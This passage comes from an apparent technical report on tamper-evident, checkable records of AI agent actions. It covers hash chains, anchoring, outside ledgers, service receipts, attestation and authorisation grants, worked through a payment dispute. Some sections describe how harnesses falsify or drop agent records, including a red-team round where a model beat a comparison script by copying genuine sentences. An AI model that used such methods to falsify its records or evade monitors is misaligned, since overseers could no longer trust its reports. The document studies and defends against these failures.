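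2. computes N(3–4) = H(L3 ‖ L4);
3. computes N(1–4) = H(N(1–2) ‖ N(3–4));
4. computes H(N(1–4) ‖ N(5–8)) and compares it with the anchored root.

If the values match, entry 3 was in the log when the vendor anchored the root. The reviewer has not seen any of the other entries.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, the same figure given in the manual for the logging software Quipu-Log.

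Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. IETF's *RFC 9162* (2021) describes Certificate Transparency, which uses public append-only logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates, and notes that the same mechanism could log any binary data. But a Merkle proof shows only that an entry is in the tree, not that the tree contains every event.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside anchor in a prototype designed for AI agents. For each action, it records:

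- the action that the model proposed;
- the result of any policy check;
- any human approval;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects;
- the documents and earlier results that the agent had used;
- hashes of the agent's code;
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one.

The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it is often confidential.

The recorder chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, normally of 100 events. It then computes

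Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where Mₜ is the root of batch t's tree. If the operator deletes a whole batch, the next value won't fit the one before the gap. The recorder sends each Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long, to a public blockchain. The events themselves stay with the operator in encrypted form. Each event has its own key, so the operator can open three events for an auditor and keep the rest closed.

Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Neither figure matters for an agent that makes payments. The cost of anchoring depends on how often the operator does it and on which blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and estimated the price for 100,000 events, at one event per second:

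| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Ethereum's main network | Cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

An intruder or a dishonest operator can rewrite entries until the next anchor, so shorter intervals are safer, and they cost little on the cheaper network.

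To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. They also created forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and can show each to a different person.

| Tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
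| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The results for edits and deletions assume that the attacker didn't recompute the later hashes. Only the anchor exposed forks, and the fork results are a better guide to a dispute because a dishonest vendor would recompute the hashes.

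Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only anchor that works for parties who never agreed on a trusted outsider. A vendor and customer with a contract can instead name a time-stamping service in it, and the researchers accept that this may be simpler and cheaper. They did not test other anchors against their own. Whichever anchor is used, someone must also keep the logged events, because nobody can recover a lost log from its hashes.

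Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the recorder is not meant to produce a complete log. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log, and a reader cannot detect that the operator left an event out of a batch before sealing it. As future work, they suggest running the program that handles the agent's tool calls in a trusted execution environment. An attestation report could then show that an unmodified version was running, although the agent might still be able to act without going through that program.

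Anchoring can help reveal discarded attempts. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, present K-Veritas, a tool for scientists. It registers every run of an experiment with an outside service as the run ends, including failures, so a researcher can't quietly keep only the best result. A purchasing agent could register every proposed payment in the same way, which would make it harder to hide an earlier rejection. K-Veritas can't detect experiments that a researcher runs without it, and an agent's register would likewise miss payments proposed outside it.

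### Records that are false from the start

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, true or not. To test this, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a widely used coding agent. They then made aider's harness, the program that runs the model and writes the record, falsify entries during the run. All 28 hash chains verified, although in 14 runs the harness had left out the model's reply and in the other 14 it had added a sentence the model never wrote.

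Most agent software doesn't offer even this much protection. Of the sixteen frameworks in Dai and colleagues' audit, thirteen kept no record meant for checking, and three kept an append-only log that the harness itself wrote. An AI model examined the source code and had to cite a file and line for every finding. A model from another company gave the same rating for fifteen of the frameworks and found no checkable record in any of them. People checked a sample of the wider audit, but that sample did not include this finding. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

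Records can be incomplete even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a research tool for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of the 28 runs that used GPT-5.5 with an unmodified SWE-agent, the records looked complete but were missing tool calls. A purchasing agent with the same fault could try to pay two suppliers at once and leave a record of only one attempt.

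Such gaps were uncommon in the other tools. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with a separate account of the same runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. But a reader who has only the record cannot tell whether it is one of the 33.

### How well readers spot a false record

Dai and colleagues then tested whether careful reading could make up for the lack of a second account. They took 115 records and made one change to a copy of each, by removing, rewriting or adding something. The changes were so subtle that a strong AI model, shown both versions side by side, did no better than chance at picking out the altered copy. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged originals and copies separately.

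| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Originals judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, preview version | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations but also wrongly flagged two in five genuine records, so a flag from Gemini alone would be weak evidence of alteration. Claude was no better at detecting larger changes than smaller ones.

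The models did much better at working out what had gone wrong in a run. In 74% to 91% of cases, they identified the fault that the agent had dealt with, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. This could give a reviewer false confidence, because a model that explains a run well may still have relied on a false record. The models also overrated their evidence. When Dai and colleagues asked them to label the passages they had cited, each model overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share that rested on more than the agent's own words.

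Whether a model catches a falsified record also depends on what it is asked. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude only what had happened in 14 runs whose records contained an invented sentence, it repeated the sentence as the agent's own report every time. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14. A reviewer who uses a model to read logs should therefore ask directly about falsification. Asking directly didn't help with omissions. Claude judged 7 of 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones.

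### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

The method that worked was to compare the harness's record with one that the harness couldn't write. Dai and colleagues built this second record outside the harness. They placed a logging program between the harness and the model to copy every request and reply, and used another program to record each process that the agent started and each file that changed.

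A script then compared the two accounts in both directions. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions, and entries found only in the record were inventions or rewrites. Auditors use the same two tests to check for completeness and occurrence.

The comparison exposed all 28 of the deliberately false records whose hash chains had verified. Dai and colleagues also tested it on altered records that it had to judge one at a time, without seeing the original:

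| Model that drove the agents | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Inventions found | Total | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exceptions |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

A harness legitimately writes some text itself, so the script needs a list of exceptions. For the DeepSeek runs, Dai and colleagues added exceptions after seeing the records, which makes the low false-alarm figure unreliable. They set every rule before the GPT-5.5 runs began, so the absence of false alarms in those 84 records is much stronger evidence. The script did report missing tool calls in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent really had dropped them.

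Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the script's rules and asked it to add falsehoods that the script would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but the model found that it could copy a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 attempts to do so succeeded. A one-line change, which allows each ledger sentence to support only one sentence in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The stricter rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another coding agent.

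A harness can also give the model false information. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failed software test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The copy of the model's traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record. The ledger of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it contained the test program's own exit code. In the payment dispute, the vendor's software could send the model a false report that the payment filter had passed a payment. A perfect copy of the model's messages would contain the same false report, so the reviewer would need a record from the filter itself.

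These experiments involved five coding tools on tasks of at most seven minutes, all with the same operator. Whoever runs the ledger could also falsify it. As a check, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and all matched the ledger exactly. Just giving the ledger to AI models changed how often they identified the fault by two percentage points or less on the main set of runs, which is a good reason to compare the records by script.

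### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

Zhao and colleagues prove that a vendor's own log can't support a claim about every action. The proof builds on their lemma about histories that leave identical records.

Suppose the vendor's log for May shows 400 payments, each approved by the filter. If the agent also made a 401st payment without the filter and the vendor left that payment out, the log would look the same.

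Corollary 1, on coverage, generalises this. If an extra action that broke the policy could always have happened without changing the independent records that the reviewer reads, a sound rule can never return "supported". That verdict is wrong if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the records would be the same if one forbidden action had also happened and the audited party had left it out of its own records. The claim would then be false, so by the lemma the verdict must be "undecidable".

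Corollary 3 extends the result to logs with signatures, hash chains and outside anchors. The anchor covers only the entries that the vendor chose to submit, so it isn't independent evidence that the log is complete. The missing 401st payment changes neither those entries nor their anchored hash, so the log still passes verification.

Zhao and colleagues' model rules out invented actions, but Dai and colleagues' results show why a reviewer should test for inventions as well.

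The corollaries describe what a reviewer needs, but having it may not be enough. For example, a second record supports a claim about every payment only if no payment could have been made without appearing in that record.

### Choosing a second writer

In practice, three parties are well placed to keep a second record:

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | What the agent did with a reply |
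| Gateway between the agent and outside services | Every action that passes through it | Actions that take another route |
| Service that receives the call, such as a bank | Actions that reached it | Rejected attempts, and calls to other services |

The model provider's copies are convenient because they may already exist, as they did for the 708 calls. They are independent only if the provider is a separate company. In the payment dispute, the vendor says it ran version 4.2 in its own confidential virtual machine. If so, the vendor was the model provider, and its copies don't independently support its claim.

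A gateway can record every kind of outside action, but only if the agent has no other way out. Dai and colleagues enforced this on the GPT-5.5 runs by confining each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no connection bypassed it. But gateways often belong to the operator and can be unreliable. Shaw cites an industry report on a language model gateway whose first logging queue silently lost data in production.

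The receiving service has the best evidence of whether an action happened. A bank, for example, can't execute a payment without receiving the instruction. It has its own reasons to keep accurate accounts and usually has no stake in a dispute between the vendor and the customer. But it won't know about an attempt that the filter stopped, or why the agent chose that supplier.

The second record must also identify who acted. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, but people can use the account too, so the verdict is "undecidable". A bank record would have the same weakness if the vendor's staff and its agent shared a login. The vendor should give the agent its own credentials and an order number that appears in both records.

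### Sello and receipts from the receiving service

Some systems produce a signed receipt for every tool call, but how much a receipt proves depends on who signs it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes receipts that the agent's own runtime signs. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't invent a tool call and produce a valid receipt for it. This helps guard against a model's mistakes but not against the operator, which controls the runtime and its key.

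Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes to have the receiving service sign instead. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent belongs to an owner, who may rely on another company to operate it. The agent carries a signed authorisation token that contains the owner's public encryption key. A call then works as follows:

1. The service checks the signature on the token, so it knows that nobody has replaced the owner's key.
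2. It performs the action or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
5. It sends the receipt to a public log built on a Merkle tree, which returns a proof that the receipt is in the log.

Later, the owner hashes the token and uses the hash to find the receipts. For each one, the owner checks the log's proof and the service's signature before decrypting the receipt. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt, because neither has the service's key. Someone who steals that key can put a false time in a receipt, but they can't change when the log received it. The owner therefore uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt came before or after the service revoked the key.

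A receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, so an owner could check 100,000 receipts in roughly half a minute. These times don't include the time to reach a public log over the network.

The receipt contains only hashes of the input and output, so someone must still produce the payment instruction before a reviewer can see the amount. If the vendor had issued the token with its own key in it, only the vendor could read the bank's receipts.

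One of the limits Figuera acknowledges is suppression. If the agent doesn't call a service that issues receipts, there is no receipt, and the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. Figuera suggests that selected services could send regular signals even when the agent is idle, so that a gap would look suspicious, but an operator could block those signals too. Suppression matters less for a payment through a bank that issues receipts, because the bank can't pay without receiving the instruction.

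A service that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for something that never happened. An action that involves several services is harder to fake, since all of them would have to collude. The public log may also leave out receipts when it is searched. If it returns only ten of twenty receipts, those ten still pass every check. The owner can reduce this risk by having services send receipts to several logs, or by searching a complete copy of the log.

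The greatest obstacle to Sello is that services have little reason to adopt it. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests it might grow if regulators required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that had them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them. Until then, a customer can get much of the benefit from records that receiving services already keep, such as bank statements and delivery logs, if the contract lets the customer obtain them directly.

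Suppose the vendor anchored its log at 09:32 on 14 May, and the bank has a matching entry for the €48,000 payment. The anchor is evidence that nobody has changed the log since then, and the bank's entry is evidence that the payment took place at 09:31. Only the vendor's log has an entry for the payment filter, so the reviewer can't tell from that entry whether the filter examined the payment, unless the attestation evidence shows that measured software wrote it.

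## Separating what ran from what was authorised

A bank's records can show that a payment took place, and an attestation report can show which software was running at the time. Neither shows that anyone authorised the payment. Evidence of permission has to come from a separate record, and a vendor can't replace that record with better evidence about the machine.

### Identity, attested state, permission and approval

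Disputes about an agent's action often mix up four facts, each of which can be true when the others are not:

| Fact | Meaning | Example where only this fact holds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request came with the agent's own credentials | A vendor employee copies the agent's login and pays an invoice from a laptop |
| Attested state | The machine had loaded the approved software | Unmodified software uses a borrowed staff login to pay an invoice that the customer's rules forbid |
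| Permission | The rules in force allowed the action | Altered software uses a staff login to pay a small invoice that needs nobody's approval |
| Approval | A person agreed to the action | A manager agrees to an invoice above the manager's own spending limit, and a colleague pays it by hand |

Some grants record a person's approval, while others only apply a standing rule, such as one that lets the agent pay any invoice below €1,000.

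*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identities of the model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. A credential for the running process shows which process is making a request, but not what it will do next. Many agents don't have their own credentials. The paper reports that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software. If the purchasing agent shares a key with other programs, the bank's record can't show which of them paid.

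### Sokolov's two axes

Sokolov proposes giving every action two verdicts. The verdict on authorisation comes from the agent's signed action record and the policy in force, and the one on the platform comes from checking the attestation report.

| Axis | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Authorised | The action had a valid authorisation when the agent took it |
| Authorisation | Unauthorised | The action had no authorisation, or an invalid or revoked one |
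| Authorisation | Indeterminate | The record is too incomplete or ambiguous to tell |
| Platform | Attested | The report passed, and the machine's state matches the operator's claim |
| Platform | Contested | The verifier checked the report, and the measurements differ from the reference values |
| Platform | Expired | The report is too old, or a key, endorsement or reference value behind it has lapsed |

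The terms combine into nine possible pairs. Genuine software that pays without permission, for example, gets "Unauthorised, Attested".

Sokolov considers "Authorised, Contested" the most interesting failure and compares it to an aircraft whose crew kept a clean logbook that the sealed flight recorder contradicts. In a payment dispute, the action record might list the finance manager, the supplier and the right amount, so someone who read only that record would find nothing wrong, even though the measurement of the model differs from the one for version 4.2.

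The vendor may have installed a routine update and forgotten to publish its reference value, so this pair doesn't prove that the vendor cheated. But it also casts doubt on the authorisation, because unapproved software may have written the approver's name into the record. The reviewer should look for the grant in the authorisation server's own log. If the grant is there, whether it covers a payment by altered software depends on its wording. A grant to "the purchasing agent" might cover it, but a grant to "version 4.2" would not.

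None of the six terms fits a run with no attestation report, or a report on which the verifier made no finding. "Unauthorised" also needs care when the only evidence is a missing authorisation. Under the rule Zhao and colleagues use, a missing grant contradicts the claim only if the log that should contain it is complete.

### The test on an emulated security chip

Sokolov tried out the platform axis on one developer's computer, using a software TPM, a program that imitates the security chip. A simulated startup extended four of the TPM's registers, one of which stood for the model. Sokolov then hashed the outcome in an invented action record and included the hash and a fresh nonce in the attestation report. A small program verified the signature and the nonce, and compared the registers with values saved from a good run.

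| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Good state and fresh nonce | Attested |
| Different value in the model's register | Contested, although the signature was valid |
| Report from the first test, presented in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome, presented with the report from the first test | Rejected before any verdict |

The second test is the important one for a dispute because its action record was in perfect order, and only the register showed that something had changed.

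The test used no real hardware or model. An ordinary program held the signing key, so the results are not evidence that a real chip would resist an operator. The model's register held a placeholder instead of the hash of a model file, and the "swapped model" was a second placeholder.

The invented action record was authorised from the start, so the test covered only three of the nine pairs and didn't test the authorisation axis. The checking program didn't examine manufacturers' certificates, and the "Expired" test covered a stale nonce but not a lapsed certificate. Sokolov calls the result a feasibility demonstration and says the next step is a study with a real chip, a full verifier and a measured model. For now, the two axes are more useful as a way to organise a reviewer's findings than as a tested system.

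### An email with a confirmation but no grant

Zhao and colleagues examine authorisation more closely in their constructed case of an agent that emails documents. The firm's policy requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

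Two of the emails involve the same user account, but only one met the policy:

| Record | Email of 4 March | Email of 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names a grant | Names no grant, but contains an on-screen confirmation under the user's account |
| Authorisation server's log | At 10:02:11, the user approved that grant for this recipient and attachment | Complete, with no grant that covers the email |
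| Mail gateway's log | Delivery at 10:02:15, with a matching attachment hash | Delivery to an outside address, with a matching attachment hash |
| Finding | Met the policy | Broke the policy |

The authorisation server recorded the approval for the first email, and the agent can't write to that server's log. The agent's own interface recorded the confirmation for the second email. That record is evidence that the interface logged an event under somebody's account, but the agent could have logged the same event without anyone clicking.

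The second email did not meet the policy, because the policy required a grant and there was none. A reviewer should treat this as separate from whether the user agreed to the email, even if a vendor claims both. The user may well have clicked the button and wanted the agent to send the document. These records cannot settle that question, though a court might still give the confirmation some weight.

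Zhao and colleagues derive Condition 2, on authorisation, from this case. To support a claim that a person approved an agent's actions, the evidence must establish both the approval and the scope the policy requires it to have. They compare this with the common business control in which one person approves a payment, another makes it, and the approval has an independent record. An agent that logs its own approvals removes that separation.

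### The IETF draft on agent identity

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by six engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, makes the same distinction. It explains how agents could use existing standards instead of new ones. An IETF working group on the identity of software workloads adopted the draft, which became draft-ietf-wimse-aims in September 2026.

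The draft builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a program act on a person's behalf. The user signs in to an authorisation server and approves the agent's request. The server gives the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token after proving its identity. The token identifies both the agent and the user it acts for. The agent never sees the user's password, and the server has its own record of the approval.

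Many agents instead pause and ask the user for confirmation in a chat window. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues write that such interactions "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie the confirmation to a grant from the authorisation server before it acts. For instance, the server can notify the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses the request outside the agent's interface. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for this fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task. This is a problem for a purchasing agent, which may learn the price only after it has started work.

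The draft also requires tamper-evident audit logs. Each event must record at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier;
- the user or system it acted for, if any;
- the tool or resource it used;
- the action requested and the decision on it;
- the time and an identifier that links related records;
- any assessment of the agent's security or risk that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access, and the reason.

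These fields would show that the purchasing agent asked to make a payment on the finance manager's behalf and that the server allowed it. They don't have to include the payee or the amount. Zhao and colleagues point out this gap and suggest adding the values to the minimum fields. The draft also follows earlier advice that services should log only a token's identifier or hash. A bank's log may therefore point to a grant without containing its terms, so the authorisation server has to keep them.

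A vendor that departs from the draft has not necessarily done anything wrong, because the draft is unfinished, creates no legal duty, and leaves each organisation to write its own policy. In the payment dispute, the requirement for a grant has to come from the customer's payment rules or the contract.

### Why the grant must name the payee and the amount

Some values in a request determine what the action does. Zhao and colleagues count an email's recipient and attachment among these effect-setting arguments. For a payment, they are the payee and the amount. The approval has to cover these values because the agent could otherwise use it for a very different action.

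Corollary 2 of Zhao and colleagues applies to a policy that requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect. If the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, no sound rule can support the claim that every action met the policy. This is true both when only the audited party recorded the approval and when an independent record leaves out one of the argument values.

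The proof applies the lemma about identical records. If the claim is true, there is another possible history in which nobody approved those values but everything else happened the same way. The independent records didn't contain the approval, and the vendor's own records can be the same in both histories, so the verdict can't be "supported".

For example, a grant log might record only that the finance manager approved "payment of the supplier's May invoice". The log would look the same whether the manager had seen an invoice for €48,000 or one for €4,800 that somebody later replaced.

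The payee's name may not be enough either. If a fraudster has persuaded the agent that the supplier uses a new bank account, a grant with only the supplier's name would seem to cover a payment to the fraudster. A grant that includes the account number is safer. The grant should also include an order number or state that the agent may use it only once, because two payments of €48,000 would otherwise both match.

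Kasselman and colleagues describe a transaction token that contains the amount and a unique identifier. A service exchanges the agent's broader access token for this narrower one and passes it on internally, so that someone who steals it can't use it for a larger payment. Because the token's issuer adds the amount when the transaction is already under way, the token can show that nobody changed the amount afterwards, but not that the finance manager approved it.

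One grant can cover several actions. Zhao and colleagues, for example, let one approval cover several listed documents for one recipient. A finance manager could likewise approve a list of five invoices, and a reviewer could still compare each payment with the list.

### Releasing a key only to attested software

Attestation can be a valid part of authorisation when the permission is meant for particular software. The owner of a secret, such as a decryption key or a login, can have a key service release it only to a machine whose attestation report matches a policy. Kasselman and colleagues mention evidence from trusted execution environments as one possible basis for issuing credentials to an agent, but don't require it.

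AWS offers this for its Nitro Enclaves. A customer could use it to protect the login that a purchasing agent needs to reach the bank:

1. The customer encrypts the login with a key that stays in AWS's key service. The key's policy allows its use only if the enclave's measurements match the approved ones.
2. The agent's software starts in an enclave and creates a key pair. It obtains an attestation document, AWS's form of attestation report, that contains the public key.
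3. The software sends the encrypted login and the attestation document to the key service.
4. The key service checks that the document came from a genuine enclave and compares its contents with the policy.
5. If they match, the service decrypts the login. It then encrypts it again with the public key from the document, as AWS explains, so only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
6. AWS logs the request. The entry includes the enclave's identifier and the measurement of its image.

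The log entry is evidence that the key service accepted an attestation document with that measurement at that time and sent the login in a form only that enclave should be able to read. It doesn't show whether the agent used the login, what it paid, or whether a person approved any payment. An agent that received the login at 06:00 could make hundreds of payments with it before the evening.

The release record can still help identify the software behind a payment. If the agent can't pay without the login, and only approved software can obtain it, a payment made with the login probably came from that software. This inference fails if someone kept another copy of the login, the software leaked it, or someone had loosened the key's policy. The reviewer should therefore ask for the policy's history as well as the log.

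The reviewer should also look for releases without attestation. AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* explains that the attestation fields appear in a log entry only when the request included a signed attestation document. If the login was successfully decrypted and the entry lacks those fields, the key service returned the login unprotected, and it may since have been used anywhere. A vendor that owns the key sets the policy and chooses where AWS delivers the log files, whereas a customer that owns the key can write the policy and keep its own log.

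Other cloud companies have similar arrangements. *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes how Microsoft's vault releases a key only to an attested environment, under a policy the owner sets when creating the key. Microsoft supports this for AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines. On Google Cloud, a workload can gain access by presenting a token from Intel's attestation service, if the token's contents meet set conditions.

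The measurement in a release policy may be too broad to identify one program. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which many packaged applications share one attested machine. The launch measurement covers the machine's base software but not the applications that start later, so different applications have the same attestation. With a policy based only on that measurement, any application on such a machine could have obtained another's secrets, so the company had to give each application a separate identity. A reviewer who finds a release record from a shared machine should check whether the record identifies the application.

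Key release also doesn't determine what users may do. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* makes a key-release authority responsible for the release policy and its audit, but leaves authorisation to the developer of the application or agent. Approved software could therefore obtain its key correctly and still make a payment that nobody had permitted. The document also warns that the scheme doesn't protect against malicious software from the model's provider, flaws in the software that runs the model, or a compromised administrator of the key service.

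### What the approver understood, and who is responsible

According to Zhao and colleagues, authorisation records cannot show what the approver understood or intended. Even if the authorisation server recorded the finance manager's approval at 09:29, with the right payee, account and amount, the manager may have misread the invoice, relied on a false summary that the agent wrote, or approved the request out of habit. A reviewer who needs to know has to ask the manager and find out what the approval screen displayed.

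Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A list of confirmations is not evidence of either. Zhao and colleagues warn that approving every action one at a time may itself encourage automation bias, so asking for more confirmations may make the problem worse. For example, a manager who approves forty payments a day may read fewer of them than one who approves a single list each week.

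Legal responsibility is also a separate matter. The finance manager may have had no authority to commit the company to €48,000, or the contract may make the vendor liable for certain mistakes even when the customer approved the payment. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. They note that the EU's AI Act classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. Parties to a dispute therefore have to rely largely on their contract and general law.

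A grant from the finance manager on the authorisation server supports the claim that the manager approved the €48,000 payment in the form the customer's payment rules require, provided the grant names the supplier and the amount and was valid at 09:31. The vendor may be able to produce only a confirmation from the agent's own interface. In that case, the missing grant contradicts the claim if the grant log is complete, but the claim can't be decided if the log is incomplete. Either way, the confirmation doesn't establish whether the manager actually agreed to the payment. A valid attestation report for the machine doesn't change any of these conclusions.

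## Preserving and presenting the evidence in a dispute

The evidence has to be complete enough for an outsider to check it without help from the vendor or the chip maker, because a dispute over a payment can take years to reach a court. By then the vendor may have scrapped the server, its engineers may have left, and the chip maker may have stopped publishing the certificates for that processor.

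### What to keep

| Item | Why a later reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw attestation reports for the processor and GPUs | To repeat every check, including the firmware version and debug setting |
| Certificates up to the manufacturer's root | To follow the chain after the manufacturer stops supplying them |
| Revocation lists of that day | To see what the verifier could have known when it accepted the report |
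| Reference values and build provenance | To connect the measurements to the approved software |
| Nonce, with the challenger's own record of when it issued it | To date the report |
| Event logs of what the machine loaded | To recompute the register values |
| The verifier's policy and program version | To see which checks the verifier made |
| Everything behind the hashes, such as the input, the output and the system prompt | To recompute the hashes |
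| Model weights, seed and sampling settings | To replay the run |
| Trusted time stamp over all of these | To show that they existed by a certain time |

Apart from the weights and some of the logs, these files are small. An AMD attestation report takes up little more than a kilobyte.

The reviewer needs the original bytes as well as the information in them. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a strict binary format for their Agent Flight Recorder because JSON, a common text format, can represent the same event in several ways. Two programs may order the fields or write a decimal number differently. If the vendor exports its log through a program that changes either of these, the hashes may no longer match even though every fact is the same.

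An anchored hash also doesn't preserve the material needed to use it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend a separate agreement between the operator and its customers or regulator to keep the events, Merkle proofs and decryption keys available. The parties also need a signed record of which blockchain account belongs to the vendor's recorder. If that account posts two hashes for the same batch, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

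Handing over decryption keys needs some care because the recorder derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch. If a court ordered disclosure of the batch key, the recipient could decrypt every event in the batch, including other customers' events.

The vendor should keep what the approver saw when giving an approval. The Agent Flight Recorder has fields for the approval prompt, the approver's identity, and the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend adding a signature that ties the approver to the specific action, because otherwise the record contains only a name that software wrote.

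Either party can time-stamp the collection by hashing all the files together and sending the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The files stay private. The customer should also receive its own copy on the day of the run, because a vendor that holds the only copy can lose it or forge one later.

### Expired certificates, revoked keys and later flaws

A signature made while its certificate was valid can still be verified after the certificate expires. Suppose a time stamp shows that a signed report existed in May 2026, and the certificate was valid until 2031. A reviewer in 2032 can check the certificate chain as it stood in May 2026 and accept the signature. Without the time stamp, the reviewer couldn't rule out that someone signed the report after 2031, when the manufacturer may no longer have been tracking whether the key had leaked.

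Time stamps also become unreliable with age, because they depend on certificates and hash functions of their own. Before that happens, a service can stamp the files and the old time stamp together. The IETF standardised a format for such renewals in 2007, as RFC 4998.

Revocation is more serious, since it may mean that somebody has stolen the key. If so, the date of the theft matters. If the manufacturer revokes a certificate in February 2027 and establishes that the key leaked in January 2027, a report time-stamped in May 2026 is still good evidence. If the key leaked in March 2026, or nobody knows when, the reviewer can't rely on the signature alone.

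The revocation list from the day of the run shows whether the verifier was right to accept the report at the time. Later lists help show whether a reviewer should still rely on it. The parties should save some later lists too, because an issuer may drop a revoked certificate from its list once the certificate expires. Someone who downloads only the 2032 list could miss a revocation from 2027.

Researchers may also find a flaw in the processor's firmware after the run. With the raw report and its certificate, a reviewer can check whether the flaw affected the firmware version in use. A stored "pass" usually lacks the detail for this. The other side's expert can also use the raw material to test the verifier's conclusion and find mistakes that a "pass" would hide. Before its audit, for example, WhatsApp's app read the firmware version from the wrong place, and a saved "pass" from that app would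 not have revealed the error.

### Authenticity, admissibility and weight

An item is authentic if it is what the party offering it claims it is. It is admissible if the rules allow the court to consider it, and authenticity is usually one of the requirements. Its weight is how much it should persuade whoever decides the case. A vendor's log can be authentic and admissible but deserve almost no weight as evidence that a payment passed the filter if the software wrote "filter passed" for every payment.

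To authenticate an item in US federal court, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. For most other conditions of admissibility, that party must convince the judge that the condition is more likely than not met. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that this higher standard comes from a 1987 Supreme Court decision and is missing from the general rule on admissibility. The committee has proposed adding it.

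### US rules for machine records

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's record with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result" (U.S. Code, 2011). For an attestation report, an engineer could describe how the processor hashes the virtual machine's memory and signs the report, then show that the checks succeed.

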